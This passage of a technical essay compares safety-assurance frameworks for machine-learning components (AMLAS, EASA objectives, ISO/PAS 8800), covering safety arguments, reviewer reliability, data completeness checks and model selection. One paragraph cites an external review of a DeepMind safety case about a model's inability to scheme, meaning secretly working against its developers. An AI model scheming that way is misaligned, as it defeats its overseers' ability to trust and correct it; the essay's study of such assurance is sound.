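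Confirmation bias remains a serious objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe, but proposes better practice as the remedy, rather than new notations. AMLAS partly follows this approach. Verifiers try to make the model fail, and teams build the argument during development, whereas the Nimrod's was produced decades after the aircraft entered service. But AMLAS's argument patterns all start from a claim that something is satisfactory.

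### Predictability and its price

Under fixed objectives, a company knows before it starts what evidence the regulator will want, and it can see from EASA's proportionality tables what it may leave out. An inspector with two competing runway-detection systems can compare the robustness evidence under objective LM-13 in both applications. With two safety cases, the inspector first has to find where each one deals with robustness. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers, reports that some safety cases run to hundreds of pages, that reviewers have to search them for the argument, and that writers may assume the reviewer knows the system as well as they do.

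The danger is that people mistake conformity for safety. In a reply to Leveson, Tracy White, who works in a regulated industry, described safety cases written by people used to prescriptive rules. These cases amount to "it's safe because we did x,y,z" and don't explain why x, y and z were enough for that project. White did not see safety cases as a way to avoid established practice, because they would normally include the same measures and give a reason for relying on them. But callers in the United States had given Leveson the impression that some companies there hoped safety cases would free them from rigorous hazard analysis.

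Accident records do not show whether safety arguments or fixed objectives give better grounds for trust. Leveson points out that civil aviation has one of the best records and uses prescriptive regulation, but in the same exchange she warns that linking accident rates to forms of regulation is "dicey at best", which applies to both sides. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objected to Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any regulator. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, accept that aviation software has a good safety record, but find that little is known about whether the standards work, or even what "work" would mean. Cautious engineers and backup systems might explain much of the record. EASA's machine-learning objectives have no record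 to assess.

A fixed list also covers only what its writers anticipated. Argument patterns can go out of date too, as York found with reinforcement learning, but a developer can add a missing branch to its own argument immediately, whereas it must wait for EASA to add a missing objective.

### Attempts to combine them

Michael Holloway of NASA worked with Patrick Graydon to reconstruct the implicit argument behind DO-178C's fixed objectives. Their reconstruction lets engineers examine the standard's reasoning once for all applicants. Someone could do the same for EASA's 130 objectives, but they would have to justify the overlap that EASA may allow between test and training data.

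The Overarching Properties go further, because the applicant argues directly for intent, correctness and innocuity. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes early use of a review method called iTest with these properties. The reviewer isolates each step of the argument and asks whether its wording is proper, its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and its conclusion is justified. For example, a reviewer might accept that the runway finder scored 97% but reject the inference that it "works in all foreseeable conditions", because none of the images shows a wet runway at night. The three common claims make applications easier to compare, but the applicant still chooses everything below them, so Leveson's worry about regulators' expertise remains.

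UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, starts from the safety case and adds a long list of prompts, or topics the case should address. Developers cannot skip the mandatory prompts, but they have more freedom with the others. Koopman (2024), whose proposals shaped the standard, defines an acceptable system as one whose safety case shows that it meets all of a comprehensive set of safety constraints. The prompts help developers make that set comprehensive. They can remind a team to consider low sun, for example, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the team's answer is good enough. Of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, nine used checklists, mostly to look for missing topics. In many cases, the checklists were based on standards such as UL 4600.

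Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, tackles confirmation bias directly. The team records possible reasons why its argument might be wrong, called defeaters, and then has to answer or openly accept each one. For the runway finder, this could work as follows:

1. The team claims that the finder meets its accuracy requirement in service, and cites the 97% score.
2. Someone raises a defeater: several test images may come from the same landings as the training images.
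3. The team checks the flight records, finds 400 such images, removes them and measures again. The score falls to 94%.
4. If 94% still meets the requirement, the team records the defeater as resolved. If not, it changes the system or the claim.
5. Another defeater, that an airport may install a new type of runway light, has no complete answer. The team records it as a residual doubt and explains why the risk is acceptable.

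The method also restricts the steps an argument may take. Chen and colleagues list five: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, splitting it into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. A "side claim" justifies each step. For example, when a claim is split, the side claim may be that the parts together cover the whole. The argument aims to reach a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn, which is difficult for a network that will process images nobody has seen. Chen and colleagues also find that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to break down a top-level claim, so a team cannot easily tell whether it has covered everything.

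Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, and that leaving resolved ones in the document could invite undue criticism from outsiders. One proposed measure of confidence is the number of defeaters resolved out of the number raised, so 18 out of 20 might look better than 3 out of 5. A team could improve that score by raising trivial doubts that it already knew how to answer.

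### Whether reviewers find the flaws

All these schemes depend on reviewers who can recognise a bad argument. The most direct evidence is old and small. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, reported a study in which two of them independently read three real safety cases, or the main diagrams from them, and marked faulty reasoning. They then agreed on a final list. The overlap in this table follows from their totals:

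| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Marked by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Both reviewers had marked only eight (18%) of the 45 flaws on the final lists. One typical flaw was in the argument that the design of the flight-crew training was valid. Three of the four supporting reasons were only that someone had specified parts of the training.

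The disagreement is partly an artefact of how the reviewers marked repeated errors. In the first case, reviewer A stopped marking a recurring faulty inference after the first few times, while reviewer B marked every instance. The airspace case is a better guide. One reviewer found ten flaws and the other eight, with four in common. If they had searched independently and every flaw had been equally easy to spot, this would imply about 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws in total, six of which both reviewers missed. Those assumptions are generous, and the total would be higher if some flaws were hard for everyone to see.

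The results also call for caution because the reviewers co-wrote the study and had no expert knowledge of the systems, two of the safety cases were preliminary, and the true number of flaws was unknown. The study shows that published safety cases can contain many weak steps and that one reviewer is not enough. Greenwell and colleagues did not try to assess whether the systems were unsafe, so the study does not show that they were.

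Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of "scheming", or secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found an incomplete top-level claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters, among other problems. Two of the reviewers checked the logic of every element, each taking a different branch and then criticising the other's work. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but because they started on different branches, it doesn't measure how many a single reviewer would miss.

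The interviews by Diemert and colleagues offer some evidence that looking for defeaters helps. All 19 practitioners used some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One practitioner's organisation had produced a safety case for every release of its product. When it first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, however, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. Only six of the 19 said they used such assessments to help decide whether to deploy a system.

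Public data on anything larger are scarce. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched papers from 2004 to 2024 and found six safety arguments that recorded defeaters, including its own team's work on small drones. None of these studies also presented the same evidence to reviewers as a list of objectives, so they cannot show that a list would have worked better.

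### A study that could settle the dispute

The choice between a safety argument and fixed objectives is currently a matter of judgement. For a learned component, it is probably best to require a fixed list of objectives as a minimum, an argument for why the list is enough for the particular system, and a record of the doubts people raised. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to this in form, though it leaves much of the detail to the company.

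Habli and colleagues, some of whom helped write AMLAS and SACE, call the empirical evidence for safety cases weak and propose a way to improve it. Researchers would assure the same kind of airborne software in three ways, using a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the usual DO-178C records. They would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers understood and controlled the hazards better, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues concede that this would be expensive and that managers are unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice. Serious events are also so rare that five years of data might not show a difference between the three methods.

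A quicker experiment could test the review step alone. Researchers would take the complete evidence for one ML component and plant known flaws in it, such as test images from flights also used for training, a missing weather condition, and an accuracy measure that does not match the safety requirement. They would present the same evidence as a safety argument, as answers to fixed objectives, or as both, and randomly assign each certification specialist to one version. For each version, they would record the share of planted flaws the specialists found, the number of false alarms, the hours spent, and how often the specialists agreed on approval.

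Such a trial would need many more than two people. If each specialist looked for a single flaw, about 93 specialists per version would be needed to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Planting ten flaws in each package would reduce that number, but by less than tenfold, because a careful reviewer is more likely to find each of them. Researchers would also need a second trial in which teams build the component under each method, since the 25 problems in the interviews emerged when developers questioned their own safety case.

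## What must be documented about data, and whether completeness can be shown

Two of the flaws that researchers could plant in such an experiment are in the data: test images from flights that also supplied training images, and a missing weather condition. AMLAS, EASA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 all require records that should help a reviewer find them. The shared flights are fairly easy to find if someone recorded which flight each image came from. The missing weather condition is much harder to find, because the reviewer has to know what the images ought to contain.

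### What each framework asks for

For the pedestrian detector, data requirements under AMLAS's four headings could look like this, with examples adapted from Hawkins and colleagues:

- Relevance: the images come from a camera mounted where the car's own camera will be, on roads with the kinds of street furniture found in the countries where the car will drive.
- Completeness: the images cover every kind of light in which the car will drive.
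- Accuracy: labellers record each pedestrian's position as the edge of the body closest to the roadway. Without such a rule, a requirement to place people within 50 centimetres of their true position would have no clear meaning.
- Balance: the images include enough people of each kind. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients.

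EASA starts from the ODD. The applicant lists the ODD's parameters under DA-03, writes the data quality requirements under DA-04, and specifies how to prepare the data under DA-05. DM-01 to DM-07 cover the work on the data themselves. EASA takes much of DA-04 from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, which explains DA-04's attention to resolution, format and protection against corruption. ED-76A's approach works less well for completeness, because a company can check a navigation database against an official list of runways, but nobody has a list of everything a camera might see.

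ISO/PAS 8800 covers data in clause 11. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard particularly emphasises two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the dataset requirements that support it. The paper also lists nine properties from which developers derive further requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (roughly, whether the data are still current), traceability and verifiability. The ISO/PAS 8800 column below follows this paper.

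| Item | AMLAS | EASA | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and traceability | A data generation log gives the sources and the reasons for using them | The applicant can trace data to their source and reproduce every operation (DA-04, DM-07) | Traceability is one of the nine properties |
| Labelling rules | Part of the accuracy requirements | The applicant writes, refines and reviews the rules (DM-02) | Part of preparing the dataset; accuracy and correctness apply |
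| Pre-processing records | Decisions and reasons go in the log | The applicant defines and documents each operation (DM-03 to DM-05) | Part of designing and preparing the dataset |
| Completeness | The data cover all stated kinds of variation, or the team justifies the gaps | The applicant reviews the data against the requirements and the ODD (DM-07) | The data cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances, with metadata filled in |
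| Representativeness | No heading of its own; relevance and balance cover parts of it | The data follow the right distribution (DM-07) | One of the nine properties |
| Independence of the test set | Developers do not see the verification data | The test set shares no data point with the other sets (DM-06, DM-07) | No information leaks through shared sources or collection methods |
| Synthetic data | Acceptable where real data are infeasible, with a justification | Can fill gaps, but test data should ideally be real | One of three kinds of data, with physically collected and augmented data |

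Dataset safety analysis is the most distinctive part of clause 11. It takes up about six pages in ISO's contents list, compared with about one each for dataset verification and validation. Developers ask how a fault in the data could lead to an accident. In one method, HAZOP, they apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset to identify possible faults, such as no pedestrians at night, fewer images of people close to the car, or wrong labels. Fault tree analysis can trace a missed pedestrian back to possible gaps in the data. These methods direct effort towards dangerous gaps, but they depend on what the experts can imagine.

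A dataset can meet a measurable requirement without serving the requirement's purpose. Abbaspour, Patil and their co-authors give the example of a dataset that must contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labelled correctly fails, but 10,000 labelled images of the same street would pass. The paper tells reviewers to verify that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but gives no calculation. Another example requires labelled pedestrians who are no more than 70% hidden. A dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would meet that limit, even though the safety concern is people behind parked vans.

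### From the source to the test set

Traceability matters most when something has gone wrong. For example, if a labelling firm misread an instruction for a month, the team has to find every image it labelled that month. EASA's rule that the applicant must be able to reproduce each operation helps with this. AMLAS's log focuses more on reasons, such as why footage from an experimental vehicle is still valid for the production car. A good record would contain both the operations and the reasons.

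For data from outside the company, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage, such as delivery by a supplier, as the origin if the applicant explains how the supplier handled the data before then. This may be unavoidable for open-source images, but it can undermine the requirement that the test set be independent. Nobody can properly check that independence if the supplier's files do not record which drive each frame came from.

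EASA asks the applicant to set quality requirements for any outside firm that labels data and to pay special attention to labelling errors. Hawkins and colleagues suggest practical checks, such as requiring at least three people to agree on each label for a bush-fire detector and having experts check a random sample of images. Neither framework sets a maximum error rate for labels, although label errors limit how accurately a test can measure performance. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect detector will score about 98%.

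Pre-processing can change what the data contain, and the change may go unnoticed. EASA's examples include converting units, filling in missing values and handling outliers (data points far from the rest). An outlier may come from a sensor fault, or it may show a person lying in the road. EASA therefore asks applicants to ensure that the data still meet their quality requirements after every transformation. DA-05 also covers data preparation in operation. If the team brightens every training image but the car's software does not brighten the live ones, the network will receive images unlike those it learned from.

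The three frameworks define independence between datasets differently. For safety-related applications, EASA explains it under DM-07 as having no data point in common. Taken literally, this would allow one video frame in the training set and the next in the test set, since they are separate data points. EASA's separate requirement that data be independently sampled should exclude this, but ISO's approach is clearer. Abbaspour, Patil and their co-authors list splitting sequential frames between datasets as a common violation, along with collecting all data on the same streets in the same weather. They also describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets used to test mapping systems. The vehicles in these datasets often revisited the same places, and performance dropped significantly when researchers separated the training and test sets by location.

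EASA's wording also conflicts with its note on DA-04, which allows some overlap for less critical applications. A runway display could be both safety-related and of low criticality, and EASA does not say which rule would prevail.

EASA is the strictest of the three on synthetic data. It expects real test data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of safe flight. The exception is surrogate models, whose test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. AMLAS accepts simulation where real data would be too dangerous or expensive to collect, but the team must identify the differences from reality and show that they do not matter. This is demanding because, if most of the dangerous scenes come from a simulator, a network could learn to recognise the simulator's graphics instead of the danger, and a test with the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

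### Counting examples in each cell

EASA suggests a direct way to check completeness. Engineers divide each ODD parameter into a few values or ranges, so that every combination forms a cell. EASA calls the cells hypercubes, because each parameter adds a dimension. The engineers then count the examples in each cell. For the pedestrian detector, the parameters might be:

| Parameter | Values | Number |
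|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, low sun, dusk or dawn, night with street lighting | 4 |
| Weather | Clear, overcast, mist, light rain, heavy rain | 5 |
| Distance to the pedestrian | Six 10-metre bands, up to 60 metres | 6 |
| Share of the person hidden | None, up to 20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% | 5 |
| Road | Residential street, main road, junction | 3 |
| Pedestrian | Adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a pram | 4 |
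| Movement | Standing, walking along the road, crossing from the left, crossing from the right | 4 |
| Speed of the car | Up to 20, 20–30, 30–40, 40–50, 50–60 km/h | 5 |

The number of cells is 4 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 144,000. With 30 images in each, the team needs 4.32 million images. EASA sets no minimum per cell, so 30 is a modest figure chosen for illustration. EASA also wants applicants to consider the completeness of the training, validation and test sets separately. If each set needs 30 images per cell, the total rises to 12.96 million.

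Some cells fall outside the ODD because the car may not exceed 40 km/h at night, which rules out two of the five speed ranges for one of the four kinds of light. This removes 14,400 cells and leaves 129,600, or just under 3.9 million images per set.

A camera recording 30 frames a second could collect 4.32 million frames in 40 hours, but most would be near-copies of the frames around them. The team needs separate encounters, and in ordinary driving some kinds are much rarer than others. Suppose one encounter in 200 involves a wheelchair user, one in 50 takes place in heavy rain, one in 10 at night, and one in 20 with the person 60–80% hidden. If these conditions are independent, all four occur together once in two million encounters, so collecting 30 examples would take about 60 million encounters. Those 30 examples would still be spread over 216 cells, because distance, road, movement and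 speed can also vary.

The size of the grid also depends on the team's choices. If engineers use three distance bands instead of six, the number of cells halves and the dataset looks more complete with no new images. A reviewer therefore needs the reasons for each division as well as the counts. Hawkins and colleagues also require such reasons when engineers divide a continuous quantity, such as distance, into levels.

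Hawkins and colleagues give a smaller example, a detector for 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that the data has no examples of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that completeness is not possible for most practical systems, and ask the team to identify any gaps and explain why these do not undermine the assurance of the system. This is more realistic than requiring data for every combination, and more informative, because a reviewer can question the explanation for a particular gap.

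Engineers can reduce the number by checking pairs of values instead of full combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that EASA anticipates this approach under another objective, LM-16. The pedestrian grid contains only 564 pairs, such as night with heavy rain or a child with low sun, and each image covers 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover every pair. But these images might include children at dusk, children in rain and rain at dusk without including a child in rain at dusk. If the detector fails only when all three occur together, checking pairs could miss the problem.

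Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center review several coverage measures that don't use cells. One draws the tightest outline without dents (a convex hull) around all the data points and treats the space inside it as covered. New examples inside the outline therefore don't increase the measured coverage, and a dataset with only very near and very distant pedestrians would appear to cover all the distances in between. Another draws a sphere around each data point and adds up their volumes, but the result can exceed 100%. A third estimates how densely the data fill each region. It works better with many parameters and can show where the data are thin.

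### What the grid leaves out

Engineers can fill every cell and still have a poor dataset, because the grid covers only the factors someone listed. All 30 images in one cell might show people in front of brick walls. If the network relies on the contrast between a coat and the bricks, it may miss someone in front of a hedge. EASA acknowledges that it is impossible to codify every image background. The same problem applies to clothing, reflections, advertising posters that show people, and many other factors.

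Adding "background" as a ninth parameter would help only a little. With ten kinds of background, the grid would grow to 1.44 million cells, and someone would still have to decide how to divide backgrounds into kinds. EASA asks experts to review the parameters under DA-07, which should catch obvious omissions. Their judgement is then part of the evidence for completeness, and the image counts are weak evidence if that judgement is wrong.

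Data from the road can expose missing categories. *What Did I Learn?*, a 2025 paper on route planners that use AI, describes two measures that De Gelder and colleagues developed for automated vehicles. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded driving covers. The second is how much of the recorded driving fits into the team's catalogue of scenarios. If 3% of the recordings fit no category, the catalogue is incomplete. The second measure is especially useful because it does not assume that the catalogue was right. It still cannot reveal a factor, such as the colour of a coat, that nobody used to define the scenarios.

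The grid also depends on metadata that records the conditions in each image. Without a record of the weather, for example, nobody can assign an image to a cell. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes a score from 0 to 100 for the assurance of an ML system. In its example system, Air Sight, some metadata lacked details of lighting or weather, which lowered the dataset's score. A lower score may understate the problem, because if the missing details concern an ODD parameter, the applicant cannot check completeness for that parameter.

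AI can supply some of the missing notes. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a partly automated method that turns vague ODD terms into detailed definitions and looks for matching examples in the images. On two widely used driving datasets, the method was up to 96.8% accurate for types of lane marking and up to 97.8% for types of road user.

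These figures are good enough to find large gaps, but not necessarily to count rare cases. Suppose 100,000 images each show one pedestrian, and 500 of the pedestrians use wheelchairs. If the method is 97.8% accurate and divides its mistakes evenly among the other three types of pedestrian, it will correctly identify about 489 wheelchair users and wrongly label about 730 other people as wheelchair users. The team would count more than 1,200 wheelchair users, most of them mislabelled. People should therefore check the images in the rarest groups, which also have the fewest images to check.

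### Comparing the data with operation

A dataset with exactly 30 images in every cell would be complete by that measure but not representative, because wheelchair users in heavy rain would appear as often as adults in sunshine. EASA expects representative data to be "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled" from the input space.

For simple parameters such as time of day, EASA suggests goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the data with the expected distribution. Suppose the car will do 60% of its driving by day, 10% in low sun, 10% at dusk or dawn and 20% at night, and the images in the dataset are split 61%, 10%, 10% and 19%. In a chi-squared test, engineers take the difference between the actual and expected number of images in each group, square it, divide it by the expected number, and add up the results. With 1,000 images, the total is 0.67 and the dataset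 passes, because the limit for four groups is about 7.8 at the usual 5% significance level. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the total is 67 and the dataset fails.

The larger dataset is no less representative. The test checks whether chance alone could explain the difference, and with enough images, chance almost never can. Stefani and colleagues therefore consider the test unsuitable for large datasets. They also describe earlier work by EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, on predicting the remaining life of a component. In that work, the tests could reject data that visibly matched the target. Raising the significance level changed the result but needed its own justification.

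As one alternative, Stefani and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the size of the mismatch and does not grow with the number of images:

D = P₁ · ln(P₁/Q₁) + … + Pₖ · ln(Pₖ/Qₖ)

Here P is the expected share of each group and Q is its share in the dataset. D is zero if the two match exactly. For the light conditions above, D is about 0.0003. Stefani and colleagues propose treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. They present these limits as engineering guidance, because EASA sets none. They also use Cramér's V, which rescales the chi-squared result to remove the effect of the dataset's size.

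A dataset can have a low divergence even when a small group is completely missing. Suppose wheelchair users should make up 0.5% of pedestrians, but the dataset contains none. The formula would give infinity, so Stefani and colleagues replace an empty group's share with one in a million. If the other groups are in proportion, D is then about 0.04, which they would class as excellent and as strong evidence of representativeness. The second step of their process, a completeness check on combinations of parameters, should find this gap, so engineers should not rely on the divergence alone.

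The method also considers one parameter at a time. If 20% of driving takes place at night and 20% in rain, a dataset can match both figures even if it includes no rainy nights. Stefani and colleagues include a separate check on pairs of parameters, but leave the joint distribution of all parameters outside their scope.

Someone also has to know the right distribution. Stefani and colleagues would take it from real-world data if possible, then from simulations, then from a physically reasonable assumption, and finally from experts or existing standards. If none of these is available, the engineer marks the parameter as undefined and investigates further. This order is sensible, and recording the source lets a reviewer see how well supported the target distribution is. Stefani and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated encounters for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, whose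 inputs are a few numbers such as distances and angles. Specifying a target distribution for everything in a street scene would be much harder.

### Methods for images

EASA warns that checks on simple parameters may be too shallow for images and mentions several methods that can work on the data themselves.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots each example along two or three of them. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and treats clusters and empty areas as possible signs of incompleteness. For the pedestrian detector, an empty area might correspond to foggy evenings. But street images may differ most in brightness or the amount of sky, so images with and without children could overlap on the plot. An evenly filled plot may also mean that the data are unrepresentative, because common conditions should produce clusters.

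Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable something is. A photograph of a crowded market has higher entropy than one of an empty road. If a group of images has unusually high entropy, the dataset probably needs more images of that kind. But the result depends on what the engineers measure. If they calculate entropy from pixels, a leafy tree may score higher than a child stepping off a pavement.

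Similarity analysis compares individual examples in different datasets. If many test images resemble nothing in the training set, one of the sets may have a gap. If they are almost identical to training images, the test may be too easy. Abbaspour, Patil and their co-authors describe a check for near-identical images that uses perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that hardly change when an image changes slightly. Researchers tried it on two driving datasets, Cirrus and KITTI. But two similar datasets can both be incomplete. If the same team collected both in summer, both will lack bare trees and winter coats.

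EASA and Daedalean's 2020 study discusses distribution discriminators, which are functions that estimate the probability that a dataset comes from the intended distribution. A discriminator must give a high probability for datasets from the intended conditions and a low one for others, such as images of snowy roads for a car that is not allowed to drive in snow. It needs no labelled images, so it is fairly cheap to test. But the test requires a dataset already known to come from the intended distribution, which is what engineers are trying to establish.

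With so many methods available, a team could try them all and report the one that makes its data look best. To avoid confirmation bias, EASA advises applicants to first set requirements for choosing and verifying a method. This is good advice, and a reviewer could check whether an applicant followed it from the dates on the documents.

### What MLEAP found

When EASA published Issue 02, it expected a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to produce further methods for checking completeness and representativeness. The project, which also studied generalisation and robustness, ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with EU funding. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)* gives the project's budget as €1,457,400. The partners were Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, France's national testing laboratory; and Numalis, which makes software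 for checking the reliability of AI.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) draws on more than 80 references and identifies over 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. Some concern the system, such as its intended autonomy. Others concern the development process, such as sampling and labelling, or other qualities of the data, such as balance. The consortium then chose the methods that seemed most applicable and tested them in three rounds. It began with small datasets to learn how the tools worked. It moved on to larger ones that the experimenters knew well, so that they could tell whether a result made sense. Finally, it applied the relevant methods to three aviation tasks:

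- transcribing radio instructions from air traffic controllers, with a target of no more than 10% wrong words despite noise and different accents
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%
- avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft, using a neural network in place of large tables of instructions

One of the earlier experiments shows how much depends on outside knowledge. The consortium compared the share of each plant family in ROSE, a set of plant images, with published figures on how weedy the families are. The comparison used only the images' written annotations. Any wider analysis would have needed an expert to decide which features of the plants or photographs mattered.

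The consortium called its results encouraging and rejected few methods. It obtained useful information about images and tables of numbers, but its experiments on numerical summaries of speech did not help. The larger problem was that most tools measure data quality in general, and no tested method could isolate even a few of the factors that affect completeness and representativeness. If a plot shows an odd cluster, an engineer still has to work out whether sampling, labelling, pre-processing or something else caused it.

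The consortium describes data quality management as a field "at a low degree of maturity" and advises developers never to rely on one method, but to use some before training and others afterwards. Methods used before training compare the data with the ODD and support DA-03 and DA-04. Later methods use the trained model to find weaknesses in the data and support DM-07. For example, if the pedestrian detector repeatedly misses people in dark clothing, the team learns that it should have made clothing a parameter. This is one of the few ways to discover a factor that nobody listed. The team should look for such patterns in the validation images rather than the test images, to keep the test set independent.

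EASA had hoped for guidelines and criteria on how and when to use each method. The project produced a table to help developers select methods and a general development process, but no procedure an applicant could simply follow. The consortium found no ready-made way to set clear requirements before collecting data, and expected each new kind of task to need its own combination of tools and expert analysis. The work by Stefani and colleagues makes some progress for data made up of short lists of numbers, but does not solve the problem for images.

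Completeness and representativeness also conflict. Developers have to include extra examples of rare cases so that the model learns them, which makes the data less like normal operation. A team can reduce the conflict by adding rare cases to the training set, keeping one test set that matches normal driving, and building a second from difficult cases. AMLAS's verification data resemble the second test set. An average score on such data is a poor estimate of how often the detector will fail in normal driving, but a failure shows where it is weak.

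As a first step, the consortium suggests that regulators require developers to document whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness for each factor, how, and why they chose that method. Experts could then judge whether the approach is sound. For one cell of the pedestrian grid, developers might record that they found 12 images of wheelchair users in heavy rain at night, staged another 18 on a test track, and rely on radar as a backup in those conditions. An assessor could ask whether the staged scenes look like real streets and whether the radar detects wheelchair users in heavy rain.

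## How the choice of model and system architecture must be justified

A developer who relies on radar to make up for missing images is using the car's architecture to justify a gap in the data. "Architecture" has two meanings here. A model's architecture is its internal design, such as the type of network and the arrangement of its layers, while a system's architecture is the arrangement of everything around the model, including other sensors, fallbacks and runtime monitors. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the ML component while it runs and triggers a safe fallback if something looks wrong.

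AMLAS covers the model in stage 4 and the surrounding system mainly in stages 1 and 6. EASA's guidance has separate objectives for the model's architecture (LM-01), the component's architecture (DA-06) and extra protection (SRM-02). ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model and system together in clause 10.

### What developers record about the model

| Decision | AMLAS | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | The development log gives the reasons, which may come from expertise or earlier practice | The applicant describes the architecture (LM-01) and sets requirements for choosing a model family (LM-02) |
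| Loss function | Part of the log if it is a key decision | The applicant explains how it relates to the performance measures (LM-02) |
| Starting weights and settings | The team shows that its tuning suits the safety requirements | The applicant states how it will set them (LM-02) |
| Training | The log explains key decisions, such as when to stop | The applicant keeps the training curves and validation results (LM-05) |
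| Choice between candidates | The team explains how it balanced conflicting requirements | The applicant considers bias and variance, and shows that training is reproducible (LM-07) |
| Tools | The log justifies the choice of software | The applicant identifies the training hardware and software (LM-02) and qualifies them if it relies on them as evidence (LM-03) |

EASA expects the planning documents to include the LM-02 requirements, whereas under AMLAS the team logs decisions as it makes them. A plan makes it harder to invent a reason for a choice afterwards. But training rarely follows the plan, so a reviewer would learn most from having both a plan and a log that explains each departure from it.

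The link between the loss function and the performance measures is easy to overlook. Suppose a pedestrian detector's loss function penalises every missed person equally, while the safety requirement concerns people within 50 metres. Training could then improve detection of distant pedestrians while making detection of near ones worse. The developer might give near pedestrians more weight in the loss function, and should record why.

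Under ISO/PAS 8800, the design should follow from the AI safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues list sources for these requirements, including the definition of the input space, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. A developer could therefore justify a network that processes several frames together by showing that an earlier design repeatedly lost track of partly hidden pedestrians. Because the standard leaves so much open, one assessor might expect a comparison with other networks, while another might accept a single design that passes its tests.

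### Whether "it scored best" is a reason

The model with the highest validation score may not be the safest, though EASA notes that developers usually choose the model with the smallest validation error. If the detector's log records only that the team compared 20 networks and chose the one with the highest validation score, it doesn't show whether that network is the safest of the 20.

In the earlier braking example, the tracker needs six detections in the 12 frames after a pedestrian comes within 50 metres. Of two hypothetical networks, A detects people in 95% of the frames it processes and takes 50 milliseconds per frame, while B detects them in 90% and takes 25. The camera produces a frame every 33 milliseconds, so A can process only every second one and must detect the pedestrian in all six frames it processes. If errors in different frames are independent, A fails in about 26% of encounters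 and B in about one in 20,000. Real errors cluster, so B would do worse than that, but A's higher detection rate is still a poor reason to choose A.

A small lead in validation accuracy may also be luck. If 20 networks all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors on 1,000 validation images are unrelated, the top scorer will typically reach about 91.8% despite being no better than the others.

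Some errors also matter more than others. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for eye disease that mistook urgent cases for routine ones 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times. A single accuracy figure would give these mistakes the same weight as harmless ones. In another example, five models exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten kinds of object, but each is best at a different kind. The right choice for a car may then depend on whether it drives in towns or in the country.

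EASA's LM-07 adds a useful check on the type of model by considering its bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a type of model is too simple for the task. Variance is how much the result changes when developers train the same type of model on different data. To estimate variance, the team could divide its recorded drives into five groups and train the network five times, leaving out a different group each time. If the five networks find between 91% and 93% of the pedestrians in the omitted drives, the choice of training drives matters little. If the results range from 84% to 96%, the best network's score may be due to a lucky selection of drives.

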